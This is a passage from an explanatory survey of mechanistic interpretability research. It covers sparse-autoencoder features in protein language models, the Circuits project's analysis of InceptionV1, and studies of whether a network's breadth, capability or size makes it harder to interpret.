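Haque and colleagues studied p-IgGen, a network with 17 million weights that writes antibody sequences one amino acid at a time. The body builds part of each antibody's heavy chain from one of six J gene segments (IGHJ1 to IGHJ6). Judged only by how well they matched these segment labels, the model's sparse features would have looked successful. A classifier trained on all of them identified the segment with an average F1 of 0.93, and the features most closely tied to a segment were active on the part of the chain that the segment encodes.

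The researchers then tried to steer the network by adding a feature's direction, multiplied by a strength α, to its activations as it generated sequences. Steering with features for IGHJ4 did not reliably increase the share of IGHJ4 antibodies. Haque and colleagues found that some features that predicted the segment marked positions that hardly vary between antibodies and had no clear causal link to the choice of segment.

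An ordered sparse autoencoder worked better. It trains a series of nested dictionaries so that the earliest entries capture the broadest patterns. As α increased, pushing along entry 12 steadily raised the share of IGHJ4 in batches of 1,000 generated antibodies (correlation 0.94), and pushing along entry 49 lowered it (correlation −0.98). Steering with ordered features also worked in two other antibody models, one of them with 764 million weights.

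The features that worked were harder to interpret because they were active across much of the chain instead of on one segment. The J segment comes at the end of the heavy chain, and p-IgGen generates the chain in order, so a feature that influences which J segment appears has to be active before that segment begins. A feature that is active only on the segment may just reflect a selection that was already determined. In this case, the features that were easiest to label did not explain how the model selected the segment.

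Steering does sometimes work with ordinary sparse features. The protein collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position. Simon and Zou found features that responded to this pattern and increased their activation at a single glycine. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability three positions later and, to a lesser extent, at further multiples of three. Steering general glycine features affected only the steered position. In *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns*, steering also raised the predicted activity of enzymes, though a prediction is weaker evidence than a laboratory measurement.

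### Features that match no annotation

Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found across ESM-2's layers. Some of the others represent known biology that the database doesn't mark, such as a coiled shape called a hexapeptide beta helix.

To describe more of them, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, the database records of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees. Claude wrote a description, then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. Language models did much worse at describing a chess network's features, perhaps because far more of biology is written down in words. But Claude also saw the new proteins' database records while predicting, so it may have succeeded partly by recognising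 related proteins. The test also covered only the strongest activation in each protein, so a description could pass without explaining where in the chain the feature is active.

Other unlabelled features may come from the data or the method. The shuffled network had learned nothing, yet it still produced features for single amino acids, because the autoencoder could pick up differences between the inputs themselves. Results also vary between networks. Features for J segments were tied to particular positions in the chain in p-IgGen but not in the other two antibody models. Haque and colleagues suggest that ordinary sparse autoencoders are inconsistent in this respect.

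Some unlabelled features may still represent biology that nobody has described. To show this, researchers would have to rule out the other explanations and then test the idea in a laboratory. Simon and Zou used one feature to propose binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes, but they say these proposals need validating.

A clearer success in the same paper involves feature 939, which responds to one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern that binds metal ions. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif recorded for the remaining protein in InterPro, another database of protein families and patterns, so the apparent false alarm was a gap in Swiss-Prot. The confirmation is limited because InterPro shows only that the motif is somewhere in the protein. The feature led the researchers to a real omission,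 though the missing information already existed in InterPro.

A feature for disulfide bonds, which link two cysteine amino acids, did not hold up as well. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, studied ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape by passing the activations of a large ESM-2 model through further layers. On annotated proteins, the feature was concentrated on the bonded pairs. On 201 proteins without functional labels, it marked 1,121 cysteines as bonded, but only 594 of them (53%) had a possible partner within 6.5 ångströms (0.65 billionths of a metre) in the predicted structure. Two cysteines must be close to form a bond. Errors in the predicted structures could explain some of the misses, but being close does not prove that a bond exists either. Someone who trusted the label because it fitted the annotated proteins would have been wrong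 about many of the cysteines in the unlabelled proteins.

### What the databases leave out

Curators can only record what researchers have studied, so well-studied proteins get more labels. This affects which features can be labelled. Simon and Zou trained their autoencoders on random sequences from a much broader collection than Swiss-Prot, but tested them on Swiss-Prot proteins. A feature that responds only to a family absent from Swiss-Prot would be unlikely to match any label. Simon and Zou also dropped concepts that appeared in too few of the test proteins. The features most likely to remain unlabelled are therefore those for rare or neglected families, and ESM-2 has many family-specific features.

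Narrowing a model's domain can make the shortage of labels worse. Haque and colleagues could not label their antibody model's features automatically, as others had done for more general protein models such as ESM-2, because they lacked labelled antibody data. They name this as one of the main limits on their work.

Even an accurate database description of a molecule may not describe what the network computes. Cells begin almost every protein with the amino acid methionine, though they often remove it later. When researchers hide the first amino acid of a protein sequence, ESM-2 usually predicts methionine, which looks as if the network has detected the start of a protein.

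Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, traced how the smallest ESM-2 arrives at this prediction and found that almost none of the process depends on the protein. Every input begins with a marker that does not represent an amino acid. One attention head in the last layer copies a signal favouring methionine from this marker to the hidden position. Earlier layers combine information about the position so that the head does this at the start of the sequence.

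The researchers tested the network on 500 proteins whose recorded first amino acid is not methionine, and it predicted methionine for most of them. It also predicted methionine for 57 of 63 varied sequences, including random strings. The six exceptions were repeats of a single amino acid. When the researchers added more and more copies of the amino acid alanine after the hidden position, the network's score for methionine barely changed, but its score for alanine rose and overtook it after nine or ten copies. They conclude that the signal for methionine is roughly constant and that other circuits sometimes outweigh it. When they ran the methionine circuit without the rest of the network, it predicted methionine at 41% of positions inside the sequence, compared with none for the full network.

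A label such as "start of protein" would match the database and give the right answer for most proteins. But it would hide that the network is applying a default, which fails on the unusual proteins that biologists would most want predictions for.

### Tracing circuits through a protein model

To follow features from layer to layer, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, trained a sparse substitute for the neurons of the same small network. An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer at a time. A cross-layer transcoder predicts each layer's output from the sparse features of that layer and all the earlier ones:

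ŷ(n) = W(1→n)·a(1) + W(2→n)·a(2) + … + W(n→n)·a(n) + b(n)

Here ŷ(n) is the predicted output of the neurons in layer n, each a is a layer's list of active features, each W is a table of learned weights that carries one layer's features to layer n, and b(n) is a constant.

Tsui and colleagues tested the substitute on recognising a protein's family. A classifier had an average F1 of 0.92 with the original network's activations, 0.82 with the substitute and 0.50 with ordinary transcoders. Circuits averaging about 150 features, less than 1% of the total, still reached 0.73.

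The circuit for protein kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, resembles a textbook account. A feature in layer 1 responds to the amino acid arginine. It contributes to a layer 3 feature for a three-amino-acid pattern that the enzyme needs for its reaction. That feature contributes to layer 5 features for the sites where the enzyme binds ATP, its fuel molecule. The researchers chose their examples partly because annotations were available, so the examples can't show how often circuits make biological sense. They also acknowledge that current knowledge limits which circuits anyone can label.

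The substitute also leaves attention unexplained. Tsui and colleagues copied the attention outputs from the original network because errors accumulated and performance fell substantially when they rebuilt those too. In the methionine case, the attention head that reads the opening marker was the most important part of the circuit. A trace that takes attention as given would show the head's effect but not what determines when the network uses it.

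Scale is another obstacle. The substitute needed about 28 million weights to imitate a network with 8 million, and the number of tables grows with the square of the number of layers. In a presentation, Tsui and colleagues point to protein models with 46 and 96 billion weights and ask whether the ability to explain such models also scales. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* extends the method to ProGen3, a model that generates proteins. Meanwhile, developers have released successors to the networks researchers have examined most closely. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) lists a 2026 release that includes ESM Cambrian, a successor to ESM-2, and ESMFold2.

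### Folding models, where some labels can be measured

For a network that predicts a protein's shape, researchers can calculate some labels instead of looking them up in a database. The electric charge of an amino acid is known from chemistry, and the distance between two amino acids can be calculated from their coordinates. These labels are available for every protein, including those no curator has studied.

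Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, used such labels to study ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. The main part of each network has 48 blocks of layers and keeps two sets of activations, one for single amino acids and one for pairs. The researchers copied activations from a protein containing a hairpin, in which the chain doubles back on itself, into a protein that normally forms helices, and also did the reverse. Copying both sets of activations in every block produced the shape of the protein they were copied from in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts.

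For the successful cases, they then copied one set of activations at a single block. The activations for single amino acids had the most effect in the first eight blocks, and those for pairs began to matter around block 25. This pattern appeared in all three networks, despite their different designs and inputs.

Lu and colleagues also found what some of the activations represent. They found a direction for charge by subtracting the average activation for negatively charged amino acids from the average for positively charged ones. When they shifted the activations of two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges in the early blocks, the networks often predicted a hairpin instead. When they shifted the two sides of a hairpin towards the same charge, ESMFold moved them about 10 ångströms further apart. Both results fit the physics, since opposite charges attract and like charges repel. In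 the late blocks, a linear probe on the activations for pairs of amino acids explained about 90% of the variation in the distance between them.

This is stronger evidence than a match with an annotation, because the researchers predicted how the shape would change and then changed it. But it concerns two of the simplest protein shapes, and copying all the activations failed in about 60% of attempts.

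Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at five of ESMFold's blocks to cover more of the model. They had a language model label 8,567 features, then estimated how strongly features at one block influence those at a later one. About 73% of the resulting links fitted known biochemistry. For example, a feature for leucine contributed to a feature for amino acids that are far apart in the chain but close together in space. This fits because leucine tends to lie buried inside a protein, where distant parts of the chain meet. Among the links that did not fit was one from a feature for glycine and histidine to a feature for disulfide bonds, which need cysteine.

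The 73% is hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy. The link from leucine to long-range contact counts as supported, but the two are so loosely connected that many wrong links could pass too. A link that contradicts biochemistry could be a fault in the method, a mistake the network makes or something biologists do not yet know, and comparing it with existing knowledge cannot show which. Liu and colleagues also tested links by removing the earlier feature while ESMFold was running. This changed the later feature 1.42 times as much as a comparable change to the activations did, which supports the links as a group but does not establish any particular one.

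## Image classifiers, and why the attempt to explain one in full stopped short

Most research on chess, Othello and protein networks explains selected features or decisions. In 2020, a group at OpenAI publicly began the Circuits project, which aimed to explain every part of one working network. They chose InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories such as "freight car" and "Granny Smith". It was well known because, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* recounts, it won the 2014 classification contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

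InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons. The project's organisers wrote on its home page at Distill, an online journal, that this was few enough for a group to go through one by one. Gabriel Goh, who worked on the project, had already commented on evhub's 2019 post that the team was translating "a fairly sophisticated vision model" into readable form and making progress.

*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) compares an unexplained network to a program whose variables have lost their names. Researchers have to work out what each neuron responds to before they can read the weights between neurons as steps in a calculation.

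### Three claims about networks

The project rested on three claims that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, called deliberately speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them. The second is that the weights connecting features form circuits that people can also understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. If universality is false, researchers have to start again with every new network.

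The researchers had some evidence for universality. Neurons that detect curves appeared in several other image classifiers, including AlexNet, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. So did high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. This pattern is common where an object in focus stands in front of a blurred background. The researchers described the evidence as anecdotal because they had compared only a few simple features.

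Nobody on the team had expected to find high-low frequency detectors. The detectors puzzled them at first but seemed simple once they had worked out the pattern. People can therefore come to understand some features they have no name for beforehand.

### What a curve detector responds to

The most thorough study in the project, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), covers only ten neurons, in a layer called mixed3b. It argues that each one responds to curves facing a particular way. InceptionV1 applies each neuron at many positions in a photograph with the same weights, so the neuron's activations form a grid showing where its pattern occurs.

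The researchers began with feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step to maximise one neuron's activation. The result was always a curve, even when they rewarded the program for producing different kinds of image. This is evidence that curves cause the neuron to activate, because the program added everything in the image to increase the neuron's response.

An image that produces a neuron's strongest response may reveal little about what causes weaker responses, so the researchers also looked at ordinary photographs. For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the neuron's activations. Images that strongly activated the neuron were reliably curves, but strong activations were very rare. The neuron was active at only about 11% of positions, and usually weakly.

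To allow for this, they weighted each activation by its size, so that an activation of 100 that occurs once counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs a hundred times. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity. The researchers attribute the large remainder to labelling errors and noisy images, and they had some evidence for this. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after looking at so many curves, and tracing the activations back to the previous layer revealed faint curves in many images he had labelled as unrelated.

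Next, the researchers drew curves with different orientations, radii and colours. The neuron responded to the right orientation across a wide range of radii, whatever the colour. Its strongest response was 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. But a barely visible change to a drawing could alter the response by several standard deviations, so an auditor could know exactly what such a neuron detects and still be unable to rely on it for a particular image.

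Rotating a photograph of a curve lowered one neuron's activation as it raised another's, so the ten neurons behaved as a family. They covered directions unevenly, leaving two large gaps for curves at certain angles and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to two different orientations partly filled these gaps.

### Reading the weights and writing them by hand

The weights show how the network builds these neurons. Each curve detector draws on a grid of five by five positions in the previous layer, which has simpler detectors for lines and small curves. Leaving out one intermediate step, its activation is

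activation = ReLU(Σ w·a + b)

Here a is the activation of one earlier neuron at one position, w is the weight connecting it to the curve detector, and b is a constant. The sum covers all 25 positions and all the neurons in the earlier layer. Olah and colleagues found that the weights from an early curve detector with the same orientation were strongly positive along an arc and small or negative around it. Weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation were negative along the arc.

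Suppose, with made-up numbers, that five positions on the arc each have a weight of 2 and b is −200. If the matching early detector has an activation of 30 at all five, the sum is 300 and the curve detector's activation is 100. If a line in the image fits the arc at only two positions, the sum is 120, and ReLU turns the resulting −80 into zero. The network detects curves by adding up evidence that short pieces of an edge line up in the right way, without a separate rule for curves.

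The team tested this account by writing its own weights. According to Olah, a short Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in artificial curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these with the original detectors on drawn curves and found that they approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the researchers had found the main algorithm, although Goh had said that the team did not want an approximation of the whole network. The original curve detectors also have many small weights that nobody has explained.

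Researchers had to trace circuits deeper in the network through more layers. InceptionV1 detects dog heads facing left and right along separate paths, each of which suppresses the other, and then combines them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah reports that when the team removed a neuron for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The team had used the circuit to predict which photographs the change would affect.

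### Cats, cars and the limits of reading neurons

InceptionV1 has many polysemantic neurons. One in a later layer, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether it was responding to something these have in common, but feature visualisation showed separate patterns of whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

Neurons with several meanings make the weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A researcher can't tell from the weight whether a car front or a cat's whiskers affects the later neuron.

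One neuron in a middle layer of the network detects only cars, by combining windows at the top of the image area it covers with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is called superposition, and it works here because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. Elhage and colleagues later studied it in toy models.

### How much of the network the team explained

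In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. If the early layers are the first five, which have 1,056 neurons, the team understood about 850 neurons there and about 2,150 of the other 9,000, or 24%. The team therefore understood less of the later layers, which are nearer to the network's decision.

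"Quite well" also covers very different amounts of work. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) say in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, their catalogue of the early layers, that they gave some neurons only a few minutes' attention. They sorted neurons into families by hand and had low confidence in some of the groupings. By the fifth layer, many neurons matched neither a simple shape or texture nor a specific object. Some seemed to be early forms of detectors for an animal's body part but still responded to much else.

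Cammarata and colleagues expected to study the ten curve detectors in a week, but the work took months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and that the extra time went into detail and new techniques. But an auditor looking for a rare second function would need that detail, since a glance at the typical images would not reveal that function.

### Why the work stopped short

The project produced nine articles between 2020 and 2021, far short of a full account of the network. Its home page at Distill has no notice that the project ended and still includes a note to expect more. Olah and colleagues did identify technical obstacles while they were still publishing. In March 2020 they wrote that neurons with several meanings were "a major challenge" that significantly limited what they could work out. The same year, Olah listed this as an open problem, along with how to extend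 the approach to very large models or to many models at once. Daniel Filan, in his review of evhub's post, doubted that inspecting neurons and weights by hand could ever scale.

The people and their interests changed too. *Zoom In* lists OpenAI as every author's employer. Olah later moved to Anthropic, and the notice for the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* lists, among its topics, why he thinks it necessary to work with the largest models. This change would have drawn effort away from InceptionV1 even if every neuron had been easy to read. The end of the project therefore shows only that a skilled team had not fully explained the network when their attention moved elsewhere, not that it cannot be explained.

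### The same network with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders address the main technical obstacle because they identify directions instead of single neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on the same five early layers. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others detected curves at several of the angles missing from the family. Combinations of neurons responded to curves at those angles, though no single neuron did. The 2020 team had not found these detectors, even though it had examined the curve neurons more closely than any others in the network.

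The autoencoders also separated some mixed neurons. One neuron responded to curves in two quite different orientations. Its activity split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty on active entries. As the penalty rose, the combined feature weakened and the two separate ones grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

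Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples without measuring how common they are. For two of the layers, the main experiments used only one of InceptionV1's parallel branches of calculation. Later experiments showed that many features are spread over several branches, so the main experiments missed some of them.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) moved on to the middle layers, where one branch held many animal features. The earlier of these layers had features for animals facing left or right, and later ones had features for particular kinds of dog. One traced circuit combined the left-facing and right-facing features into a feature for animal faces, which then fed features for white fur and dogs' legs. Bozoukov does not give a complete catalogue and says that understanding the whole network needs more work,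 probably with automatic labelling.

### Explaining a whole vision transformer

The nearest thing to a full account covers vision transformers, a newer kind of network that divides a photograph into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained sparse autoencoders throughout three of these networks and labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 for each layer they examined.

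In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than neurons, and this held in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like the narrow space between two objects. The curve detectors, however, resembled those in InceptionV1, with lines combining into simple curves and then into more complex ones. This is better evidence for universality than the team had in 2020.

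To explain a decision, Kim and colleagues connect features in successive layers and keep the connections that matter most for the chosen category. They measure how well the resulting circuit C accounts for the whole network G by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the score for that category minus the average score for all categories, and ∅ is a circuit with no features. If the full network scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the chosen circuit 9, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the average over circuits of different sizes was 94.1% for the network trained as a classifier and 85.1% and 82.3% for the other two. Randomly chosen features scored about 30%.

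One circuit showed that the classifier partly recognises freight cars by their graffiti. The researchers removed one graffiti feature and made similar changes for six other categories with flaws of this kind. The classifier's average chance of ranking a photograph of the real object above one with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. This is a useful repair, but the researchers already knew which seven categories to examine.

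Kim and colleagues' account still has large gaps. It follows features from layer to layer but, as they acknowledge, does not explain what the attention and neuron layers between them do. It averages each feature over the whole photograph, so it reveals little about where in the photograph a feature appears, and some parts of the circuits are error terms that represent whatever the autoencoder missed. The 200 labelled features are also a small sample. One feature in layer 9 is numbered 2,729, which suggests that people labelled less than 8% of that layer's dictionary.

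### A narrow task that needs a wide vocabulary

InceptionV1 is a specialist by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, because users can ask it for only one thing. But its domain is almost anything people photograph. To sort images into 1,000 fixed labels, it learned features for curves, spirals, fur, whiskers, wheels and the tops of coffee cups. Limiting a network's possible answers does not similarly limit what it has to represent to choose between them.

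The labels influenced which features the network learned. About a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, and the researchers link the network's detectors for parted fur to this. Many other features, such as curves, are not tied to any particular label.

Developers who want a smaller vocabulary would have to restrict the photographs as well as the labels. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a classifier trained on aircraft images but applied the autoencoder only to its final stage, which leaves open how much general vision such a network needs in its earlier layers.

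Restricting the images could also make the features worse. Olah noted in 2020 that networks trained to play Atari games, which have far less visual variety than ImageNet, mostly did not seem to learn meaningful features. He did not know why and listed it as an open question.

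## Is it breadth, capability or size that makes a network hard to read?

A network could be hard to read because it covers many subjects, does something difficult, or has many parts. Breadth is the range of data a network learns from and tasks it performs. Capability is how well it performs those tasks, compared with people where possible. Size is the number of weights, although the theory of superposition suggests that layer width matters most.

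Breadth, capability and size usually increase together. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues explained covered one subject, did an easy task and had a single layer. A frontier language model covers almost every subject, does many difficult tasks and has billions of weights. Researchers understand the small network far better, but the comparison can't show why, because the two networks differ in all three ways. A fair test would vary one and hold the other two constant, and few studies come close to that.

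### Larger image classifiers

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether scaling up image classifiers makes them easier to understand. Scale might help because a larger network has more units (neurons, or channels that apply one neuron across the whole image), so it may not need to overlap its features. Earlier work had also found that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

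The nine classifiers ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. For each of 84 randomly chosen units per network, crowd workers saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

People were right about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer ones did better than InceptionV1. The classifiers' own accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to understand. They were harder to understand when the example images were synthesised to maximise a unit's activation.

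The study also compared two versions of the ResNet-50 network, one trained on a million labelled photographs and the other on 400 million images from the web. This is a rough test of breadth, because the versions also differed in how much data they had and how they were trained. Their average scores were practically the same. In the networks trained on the larger collection, the later layers were easier to understand than the early ones. This pattern was much weaker in the networks trained on the smaller collection.

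The 80% score overstates how readable all nine networks were, because the two test images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. With slightly less extreme images, drawn from the 99th percentile, scores fell sharply for both networks the researchers retested, and with synthetic examples they fell close to guessing. People had learned what activates a unit most, but little about how it responds to other images. The test also treats each unit separately, so it would miss any concept that a larger network stores as a direction across many units.

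### More readable neurons, but a smaller share of them

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied a much wider range of sizes, with language models from about 100 million to 30 billion weights and vision models of up to 5 billion. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in separately trained models. In language models, they ran about 10 million tokens of the same text through two models, correlated the neurons' activations, and kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's closest match.

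The number of these neurons, R, followed a power law:

R = c·x^α

Here x is the number of neurons in the model, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α were 1, the number of shared neurons would grow in proportion to the size of the model. With an α of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by about four fifths. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend.

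As the models grew, the neurons they had in common also became more selective, while the rest continued to respond to mixtures of things. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a version of the toy model of superposition. In their account, important features get neurons of their own, and these features are much the same in similar models. Less important features share neurons in ways particular to each network, and a bigger model learns these features faster than it can separate them.

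Larger models would then be easier to search for a single concept but harder to audit neuron by neuron. They were also more capable, though, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of capability.

Research on sparse autoencoders has found scaling laws for the size of the autoencoder. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), larger autoencoders recover more and finer features, and their reconstruction error falls predictably. But those studies kept the network under examination the same, so they don't show whether a larger network needs a larger autoencoder, or how much larger.

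### Tracing one skill in 70 billion weights

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried methods developed on small language models on Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model in Hendrycks's example. They studied how, on multiple-choice questions, it gets from identifying the right answer to writing the letter beside it.

Size and capability were closely tied on the task studied. On a standard exam with four options per question, the versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion weights picked the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The largest version did so 68% of the time. The researchers could not compare the mechanism in small and large models because the small ones did not have it. They suspect that the skill appears only in larger models because such questions are rare in the training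 text, not because the task is hard.

Locating the mechanism went well. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and 45 components (32 heads and 13 blocks of neurons) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the model's choice of answer letter. Copying the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another reproduced most of the model's performance on the first question.

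The researchers had less success working out what the components compute. Some heads look at the label of the correct answer and copy it to the output. The researchers could reduce the many-dimensional vectors these heads compare to three dimensions without loss. They guessed that the three dimensions encoded "the nth item in a list". If so, relabelling the options should make little difference. With random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads appear to combine a general idea of position with something specific to the letters A to D.

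Lieberum and colleagues traced mainly the last part of the circuit, for six exam topics the model was good at. Even so, they had difficulties similar to those of the researchers who traced ladders in Leela Zero, a network about 1,500 times smaller that plays one board game.

### Equal skill with fewer connections

Developers can also make a network easier to read by changing how they train it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers only on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it, they removed parts of the network until only the parts the task needed were left.

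When sparse and ordinary networks predicted code equally well, the sparse ones needed circuits about 16 times smaller. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied that record to the end of the string. Deleting the circuits' few parts badly damaged performance on the tasks.

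Breadth and capability can't explain that gap, since the researchers matched both. When they made a network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to read. This fits the idea that overlap makes networks hard to read and that extra room helps, but extra room helps much less without sparsity. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described 100 random neurons and then used each description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time for a transformer with few neurons active at once, and 67% for an ordinary one of the same width.

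Gao and colleagues call their networks extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect them to reach frontier ability. They also couldn't keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes that limit as a challenge. Gao's team took about a day to work out each of three circuits by hand, and had chosen those three because they looked simple.

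### Two sets of rules in one network

The most direct test of breadth is *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which trained transformers of the same design as OthelloGPT on either one game or an equal mixture of two. The games were ordinary Othello and three variants. In the first variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. In the second, trapped discs disappear and a player may move beside any of their own discs. The third keeps the normal rules but scrambles the symbols for the squares.

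A mixed network, trained on two games, mostly contained one set of board features, rather than the two we would expect if breadth made a network harder to read in proportion. The researchers trained a separate probe for each game, which gave directions for facts such as "the disc on C3 is mine". Editing the network's representation of the board in one game with the other game's directions worked nearly as well as using the correct ones. In the scrambled version, the two sets of directions looked unrelated (similarity 0.03, where 1 is identical), but a single rotation per layer raised their similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

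The extra game did add a circuit to the network. Many openings are legal in both ordinary Othello and the variant with fewer flips, but lead to different boards. A block of neurons in layer 4 marks the squares where the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes this on to that layer's neurons. Chawla and colleagues measured how much of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games went to ordinary Othello's moves. Pushing the circuit one way raised this share from 0.48 to 0.68, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 0.01.

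An auditor could easily overlook such a circuit. Switching it off reduced the probability on legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but it made moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundred times more probable, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. In this case breadth left most of the network about as readable as before, but created a few rare situations where a small, separate mechanism decides the outcome.

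How different the games are also matters. The variant with disappearing discs can be recognised after a few moves, and the mixed network seemed to settle early on one game. On long games that were legal under both sets of rules, a probe in layer 5 read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. Pushing the network towards the variant worked in layers 2 and 3 but had almost no effect in layer 5, where it had worked for the other pair of games.

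These results suggest that breadth hampers interpretation less than the case for specialists assumes, at least when subjects share structure. But two board games with known rules cover far less than a language model does, and the researchers could look for a conflict because they had created it. They tested only equal mixtures of two games. Probes also did worse on the mixed networks than on those trained on one game. OthelloGPT's design seems much larger than its task requires, so the second game probably fit into spare capacity. A network with little spare capacity might have responded differently.

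### Following a network as it improves

Capability is easiest to isolate by following one network through training, because its size and subject stay the same while its skill grows. McGrath and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, and most of the human concepts they looked for became easier to read as the network learned. Readability has also come with skill in small networks, both those trained on modular addition and those that Huang and colleagues turned into programs.

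Olah conjectured that networks become harder to read again once they pass human level. This evidence can't settle whether that is true, because the probes of AlphaZero, like those of the Go networks that Tomlin and colleagues compared, tested only for concepts that people already had.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

Breadth could also matter indirectly, if a specialist needs broad training to become strong. Michaud and colleagues tested this with a puzzle. The input is a string of ones and zeros, and the first four digits are switches. Each switch selects its own four digits from the rest of the string, and the network has to say whether the number of ones among the selected digits is odd. It has to check four digits when one switch is on and 16 when all four are on.

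Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the single-switch tasks and the combined task, 27 learned the combined task. Of 40 trained on the combined task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. This is probably because the simple tasks teach the parts of the hard one. Once a network can tell whether each group of four digits contains an odd number of ones, it only has to combine four answers, whereas finding the right 16 digits from scratch is extremely hard. Networks with two hidden layers, which can compute the four answers and then combine them, learned faster than those with one.

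If real skills depend on each other like this, developers would have to train a general model first and then remove what the specialist doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues also tried this, training networks on two separate families of switch tasks and then deleting the neurons that mattered least for one family. After brief retraining on that family, the networks could often still do some of the other family's tasks. The two skills shared neurons, to a degree that varied with the random starting weights.

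An extra stage of training helped. It minimised

L + λ·Σ_g ‖θ_g‖

where L is the error on the wanted task, θ_g is the list of weights belonging to neuron g, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty applies to the length of each neuron's whole list, it pushes entire neurons to zero. Afterwards the researchers could delete more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not return.

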